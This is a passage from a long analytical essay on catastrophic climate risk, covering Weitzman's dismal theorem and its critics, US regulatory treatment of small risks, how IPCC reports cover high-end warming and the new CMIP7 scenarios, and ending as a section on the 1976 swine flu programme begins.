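| 1,000,000 | 1.38 | 0.200 |

In the middle column, every hundredfold increase in the cap adds 0.46, so the total grows without limit as the cap rises. Both tails are fat by the usual statistical definition, because their probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, but the cap matters much more for the slower-falling tail.

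Policymakers will not learn from experience where to set the cap. Losses between 100 and 10,000 account for half of the 0.92 but happen only about once in 1,000 years. Computer simulations can also miss extreme losses. A simulation that draws 10,000 random years has only about a 10% chance of including any loss above 10,000.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's 2009 article gives a reason to expect fat tails whenever people must learn about an open-ended danger from limited data. He called the result the dismal theorem.

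*C* now stands for average consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, as a multiple of today's. The theorem uses its logarithm, *Y* = ln *C*, which is 0 if consumption stays the same and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the simplest version, *Y* follows the bell-shaped normal distribution with a known mean μ and an unknown spread *s*, and a larger spread makes ruin more likely.

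Analysts estimate the spread, *s*, from *n* observations, which Weitzman loosely compares to the findings of *n* studies. They start with a prior belief about *s*, which he makes proportional to 1/*s*ᵏ. A larger *k* represents a stronger initial belief that the spread is small, but no value of *k* rules out a large spread.

When the spread of *Y* is unknown, a forecast has to average over every possible spread, and a little doubt has a large effect on the tail. If the spread is certainly 1, the chance that *Y* falls more than 5 below its mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If there is a 1% chance that the spread is really 3, that chance rises to about 1 in 2,000. Averaging over all possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks roughly like 1/|*y*|ⁿ⁺ᵏ. More studies make this tail thinner, but with any finite number of studies it shrinks more slowly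 than an exponential.

Weitzman uses a standard utility function, *C*^(1−η) ÷ (1−η), where *C* is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is then worth *C*^(−η). With η = 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much to people who consume a tenth of today's amount, and 10,000 times as much to people who consume a hundredth. In terms of *Y* = ln *C*, its value is e^(−η*Y*), which grows exponentially as *Y* falls.

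The amount that people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is β × E[e^(−η*Y*)], where β discounts the future and E means the average over the forecast. If analysts knew *s*, this amount would be finite, at β × exp(−ημ + η²*s*²/2). When they don't know *s*, the average is infinite, because as *Y* falls towards ruin, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of |*Y*|. If η is above 1, the expected loss of welfare is also infinite.

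To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below a floor *D*. He based the floor on λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower chance of catastrophe. When η = 2, *D* = 1 ÷ (1 + λ). Studies of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. For a whole civilisation, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much. Weitzman proved that for any *n* and *k*, the price of a guaranteed future unit of consumption grows without limit as λ rises.

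The choice of λ matters even when nobody disputes the probability of catastrophe. Weitzman calculated that, with λ = 1,000, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33% when λ is 100 and 98% when it is 10,000.

### Is the infinity a mistake?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He set out his objections at more length in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a draft for discussion. One objection concerns the utility function. If an asteroid might destroy humanity and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, a society with Weitzman's utility function and no floor would pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive,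 so Nordhaus proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

The economist Robert Pindyck made a similar objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). If the value of an extra unit of consumption has a limit, the expected loss is no longer infinite, and a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one.

Weitzman fitted a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve to the same two assumptions, that doubling carbon dioxide has a 50% chance of causing more than 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of causing more than 4.5°C. He then applied both curves to a greenhouse gas concentration of 700 parts per million, roughly the level at which he said it stabilizes in standard analyses. The chance of passing 5°C is 25% with the fat-tailed curve and 29% with the thin-tailed one, while the chance of passing 10°C is 3.2% with the fat-tailed curve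 and 0.1% with the thin-tailed one. If warming beyond 5°C would do no further harm, the thin tail justifies slightly more spending. The fat tail matters more if 10°C would be far worse than 5°C.

Weitzman accepted that the infinity could be removed and called it "a side show". For him, the real problem was that the finite answer depends on details nobody can check, such as where an analyst cuts off the tail. This reply seems right, but in making it he gave up the most striking part of the theorem. He had already denied in the 2009 article that society should spend all its consumption on preventing climate change.

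### How fat is the tail?

Another objection is that evidence can limit the tail. Nordhaus used an ice core from Vostok in Antarctica, which records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the relationship between the two overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet and so provides an upper bound. He put this bound at about 10.8°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide and suggested ruling out anything above about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of argument in 2009, writing that even if physics limits the warming, economists have no comparable limit on the damage from extreme warming.

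The two also disagreed about how to combine 22 published studies of the climate's response. Each study implied a level of warming that had a 5% chance of being exceeded, and Weitzman averaged these levels to get 7°C. After allowing for slow feedbacks, he assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C, figures he called "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus objected that if the studies contain independent evidence, analysts should pool it before working out the extremes. In his example, averaging the upper limits from a sample of 10 observations and a sample of 10,000 gives about 0.36, while pooling the observations gives about 0.02.

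In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that most climate scientists see the studies as different models, not as repeated measurements with one model. He added that he would still find the chance of exceeding 6.4°C disturbing even if the objection cut it from 5% to 2%. Pooling the studies makes sense if their errors are independent, but a mistake shared by the models would make the pooled estimate look more certain than it is. The dispute is therefore partly about how much the studies have in common, which a statistical formula cannot settle. Later research on high-end warming is relevant to the temperature estimates but does not settle the damage function.

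Nordhaus also estimated the tail from economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its starting level shrinks in proportion to *c*ᵃ, the average in the dismal theorem is finite whenever *a* is greater than η. Nordhaus's estimates of *a* ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, and he concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

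That conclusion is less secure for the worst disasters. Weitzman used η = 2, and the two lowest estimates of *a* have margins of error that include 2. The most extreme part of the main sample comes entirely from Liberia. A collapsing country can also receive aid from abroad, which might not be possible in a global catastrophe. The data are useful evidence about national disasters but cannot rule out a worse event that has never happened.

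### What a policy can change

Nordhaus's most important objection may be that the theorem does not show what a government should do, even when the expected loss is enormous. For example, if no programme can stop the largest asteroids, their existence does not affect the choice between programmes.

With the simple tail of 0.1/*x*, a policy that prevents every loss between 1 and 100 but none of the larger ones is worth 0.46 a year whatever the cap. A policy that lowers the chance of every loss by a tenth, from 0.1/*x* to 0.09/*x*, is worth 0.01 ln *C*, which rises with the cap *C*. Cutting emissions is probably closer to the second policy, since it makes every level of warming less likely but might not prevent some of the worst outcomes.

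The economist Antony Millner reviewed the dispute in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He found that the objections about policy and fat tails were valid for Weitzman's original model, but that economists could extend the model to meet them. The objections to the utility function were stronger, though they raise the question of how a society should value a catastrophe. Millner showed that some ways of combining individual preferences make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when no individual considers it infinitely bad.

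Governments can also learn and change course, which a model with only two periods leaves out. Weitzman doubted that this would help much with climate change because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. If concentrations peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, they would still be about 650 after a century and about 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation. Waiting may therefore rule out a return to a cooler climate, even though it leaves governments free to choose a cheaper policy later.

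These objections rule out the infinite expected loss as a guide to spending, but two narrower claims still hold. First, uncertainty about a model's parameters makes extreme outcomes more likely than the best single estimate of those parameters implies. Second, when a policy changes the chance of very large losses, its estimated value can depend heavily on a cap that the data do not determine. An analysis that cuts off the tail without explanation therefore underweights the catastrophe relative to its expected loss, although nobody can say by exactly how much.

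Weitzman thought the result favoured stronger action on emissions but admitted that it did not show how much stronger. He also warned that remedies can have fat tails too, since buried carbon dioxide might escape. He argued that if a policymaker gives equal credence to a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one, policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, just as homeowners buy fire insurance although most houses never burn. The argument is sound only if the policymaker has good reason to give the two models equal credence.

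### The carbon price in practice

In 2010, a working group of American agencies published a social cost of carbon based on three models. DICE included an allowance for catastrophe in its smooth damage curve. PAGE included an abrupt, large loss that became more likely as temperatures rose, and FUND did not model catastrophe separately. The group also assumed that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than 10°C of warming, the sort of cap that Weitzman criticised.

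The group's central estimate was $21 a tonne. It also published the 95th percentile of the model results, $65, to represent worse-than-expected damage. This was better than publishing only an average. But a 95th percentile does not depend on how bad the worst 5% of results are, so the $65 would stay the same even if the worst 1% became ten times worse.

In late 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency raised the central estimate of the social cost of carbon to $190 a tonne. Much of the increase came from a lower discount rate, and the new models still left out many possible tipping points, at which the climate would change abruptly or irreversibly. A higher estimate can therefore lead to stricter rules without giving a catastrophe much more weight relative to ordinary damage.

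### When the law allows a zero

Agencies sometimes treat a small risk as zero. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Alasdair Phillips-Robins noted that the Supreme Court has allowed this in some circumstances for small and uncertain risks of disaster. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity after operators sealed the site. The Court stressed that the commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, and that judges should be especially deferential about predictions at the frontiers of science.

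Other cases show that whether a very small risk justifies regulation depends on the statute. In a 1980 case about workplace benzene, the leading opinion required the regulator to show a significant risk before acting. It suggested that a one in a billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, while one in a thousand might be. But in 1987 a federal appeals court refused to let regulators approve a dye with an estimated cancer risk of one in 19 billion, because Congress had banned all colour additives that cause cancer.

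A probability cut-off saves work, since no agency can study every conceivable disaster, and it does little harm when the tail is thin. With the tail of 0.1/*x*, however, ignoring every loss with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded is the same as setting the cap at 100, which removes half of the expected loss counted up to 10,000. Weitzman objected to this habit of setting small, imprecise probabilities to zero. Imprecision is a poor reason to leave the tail out, because it suggests that the tail may be fatter.

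### Two versions of Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of rules. The 2003 version called for a formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule would have economic effects of at least $1 billion a year. If scientific uncertainty was too great to assign probabilities, agencies could present several plausible scenarios and any information that might help show which was most likely.

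Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, criticised this passage for giving no guidance on how to build the scenarios or use the results. An agency could describe a catastrophe in one paragraph and then base its decision on a table of benefits that left the catastrophe out. The 2003 circular also told agencies to discount at 3% and 7%, although it recognised that decisions affecting future generations raise special ethical questions and that those generations cannot take part in making the decisions.

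The budget office replaced the circular in November 2023. The new version lowered the main discount rate to 2% and allowed still lower rates for effects in the distant future. Both changes gave more weight to a catastrophe a century away, but only if an agency had estimated its probability and size.

The new version lasted a little over a year. On 31 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 circular. He had already disbanded the working group on the social cost of carbon and withdrawn its estimates on 20 January. In May 2025, the budget office told agencies not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required one. Under that instruction, agencies usually leave both ordinary and catastrophic climate damage out of the calculation.

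### Proposals for catastrophes without probabilities

Farber, a law professor, proposed several methods for when agencies cannot estimate the odds. The simplest, called α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the best and worst plausible outcomes, with a weight of α on the worst. In his example, one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion. The weighted average is $5.5 billion if α is 0.5 and $7.3 billion if α is 0.7. A rule that would cost $6 billion and prevent all the harm would therefore pass a cost-benefit test if α is 0.7 but not if it is 0.5.

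Farber likes this method partly because it is transparent. Officials must decide which outcomes are plausible and how pessimistic to be, and legislators and journalists can challenge their choices. But the worst plausible outcome is another cap, and the method is more sensitive to it than expected loss is. Suppose the best outcome is no loss and α is 0.5. Raising the worst loss from 100 to 10,000 increases the planning figure from 50 to 5,000. With the simple tail of 0.1/*x*, the same change only doubles the expected loss.

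In robust decision making, a technique from RAND, analysts test possible policies against hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which each policy fails, and then revise the policies. They don't have to choose a single worst case. The technique can reveal a cheap safeguard that works in most of the futures tested. It is harder to use when every safeguard is expensive, because someone still has to decide which failures are worth paying to prevent.

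Farber also wanted agencies to follow a rule that the Council on Environmental Quality had written for environmental impact statements. The rule required agencies to identify missing information, explain why it mattered, and consider unlikely catastrophic effects if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. It was a practical model because agencies and courts already knew it. The council removed the rule in 2025, along with its other regulations on impact statements.

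Some legal scholars would give precaution a larger role. Farber describes several versions of a principle for catastrophic harm that Cass Sunstein has proposed. The mildest requires regulators to consider even very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger version adds a margin of safety that depends on its cost, and under the strongest, regulators try to eliminate the worst case.

Phillips-Robins rejected precaution as a substitute for cost-benefit analysis. He imagined a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but had a 0.001% chance of harming millions of people. A regulator who looked only at the worst case would ban it. He also argued that deep uncertainty is incoherent as an idea for policymakers, because every decision implies some view of the odds. This goes a little too far, because a decision may imply only a limit on the odds. If a government refuses to spend 22 units a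 year to remove a risk of losing 1,000 units, the refusal implies at most that it puts the annual chance below 2.2%. Its estimate could be 2% or one in a million, or it could have no estimate at all.

He proposed amending Circular A-4 so that agencies would quantify catastrophic risks where they could and also explain in words why a policy was justified. A separate executive order would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work. Non-binding principles would discourage agencies from ignoring a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

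The written explanation is meant to guard against the opposite error of letting a tiny and doubtful probability dominate a decision because the possible loss is so large. Phillips-Robins cited the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that value, removing a one in a million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and removing a one in a billion chance only $600,000. An agency that could not tell which probability was closer to the truth would have no reliable dollar figure, but it could still explain what evidence there was for the danger and why the proposed policy would reduce it.

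## High-end warming in the reports of the IPCC

Estimates of the economic damage from a climate catastrophe start from what scientists know about severe warming. Governments get much of that knowledge from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member governments. If IPCC reports give little space to high-end warming (3°C or more above pre-industrial levels), ministers may overlook it.

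The panel assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Over a cycle of five to seven years, its authors write three long reports, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. They condense each report into a technical summary and draft a much shorter Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line. Journalists and officials mostly use the short summary.

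### Where an extreme can drop out

IPCC authors can assess only what others have published, so an outcome that nobody has modelled may never be considered. They also rate their confidence in many findings on a five-level scale, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), a study that uses these ratings, notes that the final reports largely exclude statements with very low confidence.

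Confidence is different from probability. Scientists may have very low confidence in a claim about a collapsing ice sheet because they understand ice sheets poorly, regardless of how likely a collapse is. Omitting such claims keeps speculation out of the reports, but it also excludes some outcomes only because their probability is poorly known.

The IPCC gives many results as a "likely" range, which has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. For climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, the likely range in the sixth assessment is 2.5–4°C. If the remaining probability is split equally between both sides, an official who plans for nothing above 4°C could be ignoring about a one-in-six chance that the true value is higher.

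The IPCC recommends calling a low-probability outcome "unlikely" rather than saying that it has "a small probability". *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, in which negative wording such as "unlikely" made people think scientists agreed less about the outcome. Readers may therefore think a small chance is disputed when it is well established.

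Finally, governments can reject text when they approve the short summary. *Stavins and Tol on IPCC WG3* (Curry, 2014) republished a complaint by the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to lead a chapter on international cooperation. He objected to asking authors for years of voluntary work that governments would inevitably reject, and wanted the panel to publicise the technical summary instead. Skeptical Science, a website that answers criticisms of climate science, describes a related argument that government sign-off makes the reports too conservative because governments prefer the status quo. Stavins's experience is good evidence that governments remove text they dislike, but only weak evidence that they remove extremes, because he was writing about treaties.

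### The ice that models could not handle

In 2007, the panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, compared with the end of the twentieth century. It stated in the table's heading that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The projections assumed that ice from Greenland and Antarctica would keep flowing into the sea at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003. Scientists knew that the flow might speed up, but their models could not reproduce the process, and the panel found too little published work to quantify it.

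The text did warn readers that the top of the range would rise by another 10 to 20 cm if the flow increased in proportion to temperature. It added that larger values could not be excluded, and that too little was known to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

A coastal engineer who used 59 cm in a design would have treated faster ice flow as impossible, although the report stated a few lines away that it was possible. The panel's 2001 report had put the top of its range at 88 cm, so anyone who compared only the headline figures might have thought that the danger had shrunk. The problem began in the research, long before delegates saw the text, and changing the approval procedure would not have improved the ice models.

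The panel handled the same gap in knowledge differently in 2021. Its main projections of sea level rise by 2100 ranged from 0.28 to 1.01 m, depending on emissions, but it added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m if emissions were very high. It had low confidence in this figure and gave it no probability. This approach seems better, because planners can test a sea wall against a 2 m rise without knowing how likely it is.

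Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that such caution is a habit among scientists, who tend to err towards less alarming predictions. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms of restraint. Their cases included the West Antarctic ice sheet and the loss of ozone over the Arctic. They also found predictions that had been too alarming, but fewer. They examined only a few cases, which can show that the habit exists but not how common it is.

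### Counting degrees

*Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted every temperature written in the form "3°C" in the three main volumes of the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, and in three special reports from 2018 and 2019. It then compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability.

The probabilities came from *Climate Shock*, a 2015 book by Weitzman and Gernot Wagner, which gives the chance of each level of warming for a given concentration of carbon dioxide. The researchers chose concentrations of 550 parts per million, where they expected countries' stated policies to lead, and 700 parts per million, which many scenarios then in use exceeded by 2100.

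At 700 parts per million, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but accounted for just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability but accounted for less than 1%. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C. The mismatch was smaller at 550 parts per million.

Extreme warming received even less coverage than the raw count suggests, because many mentions of high temperatures were not about future warming. The researchers checked the mentions of temperatures between 5°C and 10°C by hand. The share that referred to a change in the planet's average temperature ranged from 57% for 7°C to none for 10°C, and most of those mentions concerned the last ice age or climate sensitivity. The 2014 volume on impacts mentioned 8°C only three times, and one of those mentions was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the temperature that suits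 salmon.

The size of the mismatch depends heavily on the chosen concentration of carbon dioxide. The 10% chance of 6°C applies only if the concentration reaches 700 parts per million. If the chance of reaching that level is one in four, and 6°C is practically impossible otherwise, the overall chance of 6°C is 2.5%. This is still well above 6°C's share of the mentions, but the mismatch is much smaller.

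Jehn and colleagues report that, at 550 parts per million, mentions of different amounts of warming roughly match their probabilities if the special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested, is left out. This is a stronger reason to doubt the claim of severe neglect, which requires either counting that report or expecting emissions above the level implied by stated policies. Expecting higher emissions was reasonable in 2021, since governments often miss their targets, but counting words cannot support that political forecast.

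In 2022, Jehn and colleagues extended the count to the panel's reports since its first assessment. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C about equally often. The fifth shifted towards lower temperatures, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were above 2°C. The special report on 1.5°C explains little of this shift, because removing it cuts the share of mentions at 1.5°C only from 49% to 45%. Coverage was most balanced in the synthesis reports, which combine the findings of the three main volumes, so policymakers who read those may be better informed than the overall count implies.

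### What the counts miss

Scientists often describe severe warming by the name of an emissions scenario instead of a temperature. RCP8.5, for years the highest of the standard scenarios, leads to roughly 4.3°C of warming by 2100, and many studies of crops, floods and species loss compared it with a low-emission scenario. A chapter could therefore discuss RCP8.5 at length without mentioning 4°C. Mentions of RCP8.5 rose by roughly 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, while high temperatures fell as a share of all temperature mentions. Part of the shift that the 2022 count found may therefore be a change in how authors label severe warming.

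Mentions of a low temperature may also be a poor guide to the warming that researchers studied. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, 1.5°C and 2°C have been policy targets, so a passage about a much hotter world still adds to the count for 1.5°C if it mentions that the world will miss that target.

The panel's "very likely" range for climate sensitivity, which has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, narrowed from 1–6°C in the fifth assessment to 2–5°C in the sixth. The 2015 curve therefore probably overstates the chance of 6°C. But the new range also excludes more low values, so it cannot explain why mentions moved towards 1.5°C.

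It is also not obvious that how often a level of warming is mentioned should match its probability. Judged by expected loss, 6°C deserves more attention than its probability alone would suggest. But a government that has promised to stay below 2°C has good reason to ask for many studies of how to do it. The IPCC stated in its fifth assessment that quantitative estimates of the total impact of warming above 3°C are rare. This is stronger evidence of neglect than any of the counts, because it concerns the research itself and comes from people who had read the literature.

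### The "Climate Endgame" dispute

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a research programme on the worst effects of climate change. It called for research into how warming might cause mass extinctions, mass deaths and failures that trigger one another, such as war or financial collapse, with the results combined in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". It defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

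They gave several reasons for studying outcomes that may be unlikely. Some decision rules, such as ranking policies by their worst result, require a description of that result. Knowledge of extremes would also help governments judge last-resort measures. For example, spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight might improve the most likely outcome but make the worst one more severe. They also noted that research on nuclear winter in 1983 had strengthened support for disarmament.

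In the four main maize-producing regions, the annual chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% with 2°C of warming to 86% with 4°C. A planner who assumed that this chance grows in proportion to warming would expect about 14% at 4°C.

"Climate Endgame" (2022), a paper led by Luke Kemp, attributed the neglect of catastrophic climate outcomes to the Paris targets, the culture of caution that Brysse and colleagues had described, and the difficulty of studying risks that interact. It also cited both text-mining studies of IPCC reports. Kemp co-wrote those studies, so their counts of temperature mentions are not independent support for the paper's argument.

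The 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C, which Kemp and colleagues attributed to the sixth assessment, looks doubtful. The assessment's very likely range of 2–5°C leaves at most a 10% chance of anything above 5°C, so there would have to be at least an 8% chance of a value between 4.5°C and 5°C. This is possible but hard to reconcile with a likely range that stops at 4°C.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in a letter titled "Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated". They agreed that catastrophes deserve study but denied that researchers were neglecting them. As evidence, they counted how often the sixth assessment's volume on impacts used the high-emission scenarios SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5, the latter being the successor to RCP8.5.

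Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that these scenarios describe only human emissions, and that each scenario could lead to a range of temperatures. Using one is therefore not the same as assessing an extreme risk. They also objected that most modelling stops in 2100 and so leaves out later warming.

Each side counted what favoured its case. A study of wheat yields under SSP5-8.5 supports Burgess and his co-authors by showing that researchers do study a world 4°C warmer. It does not address what Kemp and colleagues asked, which is what happens when harvests fail in several regions at once and governments react badly. Researchers have probably studied the direct effects of high emissions a great deal and the resulting social breakdown very little, in which case both sides are right about part of the literature.

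The letter also criticized scientists for treating a very high emissions scenario as the normal course of events. This can distort policy even when researchers study catastrophes too little. A city that designs its drains for SSP5-8.5 as though it were the most likely future may overspend on drains and still have no plan for a global food shortage.

### Summaries that lean towards the severe end

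Recent evidence seems to contradict the idea that the panel plays down extremes. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of claims from all six assessments and ten large American and British news outlets. Each pair matched a claim in a technical summary with its counterpart in the Summary for Policymakers, or a claim in the Summary for Policymakers with its counterpart in a news article. In both comparisons, the later version leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence but stayed within the panel's accepted ranges.

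Pielke, who welcomed the result, explains in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the models scored each pair from −2 to +2, with positive numbers for a shift towards the severe end. The average shift between the two summaries was 4% to 13% of the maximum, depending on the assessment, and news coverage added another 5% to 9%. A 13% shift is an average of 0.26 points, equivalent to about a quarter of the claims moving up one step and the rest staying where they were.

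The evidence is still preliminary. Scores from three language models showed a shift in the same direction, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it, but similar models can share a bias. For instance, they might score a short, emphatic sentence as more severe than a long, heavily qualified one, even when the numbers are the same.

Pielke overstates the result when he concludes that the study "comprehensively refutes" the claim that climate scientists play down their findings. Brysse and colleagues were writing about the predictions that scientists make, whereas Galiani and colleagues took the predictions in the technical summary as given and measured what happened to them afterwards. Pielke himself points out that the study covered only two steps of a process that he divides into seven.

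Both findings can be true of the same report. The shift between the technical and short summaries was largest in the fourth assessment, published in 2007, which also left accelerating ice out of its sea-level range. A summary that quoted only the top of that range, 59 cm, and dropped the bottom, 18 cm, would score high for severity, but its readers would still learn nothing about a rise of 1 m, which was outside the range. Comparing matching claims also cannot detect an outcome that both summaries omit, or one that appears only in the technical summary and so has no match.

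Text mining has the opposite limitation. It measures how often a text mentions 4°C, but not whether the text describes the effects of 4°C mildly or dramatically. A summary could therefore produce both results if it devoted nine-tenths of its text to warming of 2°C or less and emphasised the worst estimate for each effect.

Emphasizing the severe end of a range can be reasonable. If damage rises steeply near the top of the range, the expected loss is higher than the loss at the midpoint, and a summary that gives both ends equal emphasis may lead readers to underestimate it. Galiani and colleagues compared the summaries with the technical text, which is a sound way to check whether the summaries are faithful to that text, but not whether they convey the expected loss.

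Their results count against the explanation that high-end warming is neglected because governments regularly use the approval process to make the science sound milder. If they did, the short summaries should be less severe than the technical ones, but they are more severe. Delegates might still soften a draft that was originally stronger. To find out, researchers would have to compare the drafts that enter the approval meetings with the approved texts.

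Pielke also makes a fair point about scenarios. The study found that authors and journalists rarely exaggerated by picking the worst scenario, but the top of a range often comes from the highest scenario anyway, as does the 1.01 m at the top of the 2021 sea-level range. Anyone who emphasises that number also emphasises a scenario with very high emissions, even without naming it.

### A lower top scenario

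Climate modellers have now replaced the scenarios at the centre of this argument. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill et al., April 2026) describes the design of the new set, which modelling groups will use for the seventh assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have recently grown more slowly than that scenario assumed.

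The table combines emissions figures from Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, with warming estimates from Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2100 (billion tonnes) | Central estimate of warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old highest scenario | 7,380 | 4.7°C |
| High, the new highest scenario | 3,438 | 3.3°C |
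| Medium, which continues current policies | 2,528 | 2.9°C |

The top of the range had been between 4.6°C and 4.9°C in each of the three previous rounds, according to Hausfather. The change supports the critics who thought research relied too heavily on very high emissions. *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) argues that tens of thousands of papers used scenarios that describe "impossible futures". That claim is stronger than what the designers wrote. They called a scenario plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, described plausibility as a subjective judgement, and acknowledged that the future might fall outside their range.

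In the new figures, the central estimate under current policies reaches 3°C in about 2110, so that much warming is closer to an expected outcome than an extreme one. The low share of mentions of 3°C in the sixth assessment therefore still looks like a gap. The case that researchers neglect 6°C relative to its probability has become weaker, because very high emissions now seem less likely.

The central estimates across all seven new scenarios span 1.6–3.3°C, but this is not the full range of possible warming. The climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate, or warming soils and forests may release more carbon than models project. According to the *cmip7 scenarios explainer* from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which oversees the project, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the high scenario. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives the same warning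 and puts the central estimate for that scenario slightly higher, at about 3.5°C. Even with current policies, there is a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

A cautious planner therefore needs to consider medium scenarios as well as the highest one. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner gives the high scenario a 10% chance, the medium one 60%, and lower-emissions scenarios the remaining 30%, and that the chance of passing 4°C by 2100 is 25% in the high scenario, 5% in the medium one and zero in the others. The overall chance is then 2.5% + 3%, or 5.5%, and more than half of it comes from the medium scenario.

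The planner would have to supply those weights. Van Vuuren and colleagues declined to give probabilities, arguing that any method requires subjective choices that experts do not widely share. They specified only that emissions in the high scenario should be "as high as plausible", and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the middle ones. This is an honest response to deep uncertainty, but officials who need to calculate an expected loss will have to invent or borrow weights. Some will probably treat the medium scenario as a forecast, although its designers say it is not the most likely future.

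The scenarios also assume that climate change does not damage the societies producing the emissions. The designers left this damage out so that other researchers could estimate it separately without counting it twice. They acknowledge that the assumption matters most in the high scenario, where the damage would be greatest. A world with failing harvests might burn less fuel because it was poorer, or abandon its climate policies because it had more urgent problems. The standard scenarios include neither of these chain reactions, which are the kind that Kemp and colleagues wanted scientists to study.

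The seventh assessment should go further than earlier ones in some respects. In 2025, governments agreed on an outline for the physical science volume that includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely, high-impact events. The new scenarios also have extensions to 2500, which partly addresses the complaint that modelling stops in 2100. However, modelling groups have only just begun the full simulations, and Carbon Brief's *Guest post* describes a continuing dispute between countries over when the panel should publish. Until it does, officials will have to rely on the sixth assessment, even though the new scenarios no longer include its highest one.

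## The swine flu programmes of 1976 and 2009

Governments do sometimes act on an extreme risk before it arrives. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a strain of swine flu that then disappeared. In 2009 Britain planned to buy two doses of vaccine for every resident against another strain, which turned out to be mild for most people. Critics called both programmes overreactions.

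The record of what officials knew when they committed to the 1976 programme is unusually full. Joseph Califano, who became the American health secretary in January 1977, asked two Harvard academics, Neustadt and Fineberg, to reconstruct the decision. For their report, *The Swine Flu Affair*, they used official files and interviews, and looked for at least three accounts of each important meeting. The people they interviewed already knew how the programme had turned out, so their memories of what they had thought are less reliable than what they wrote at the time.

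### A death at Fort Dix

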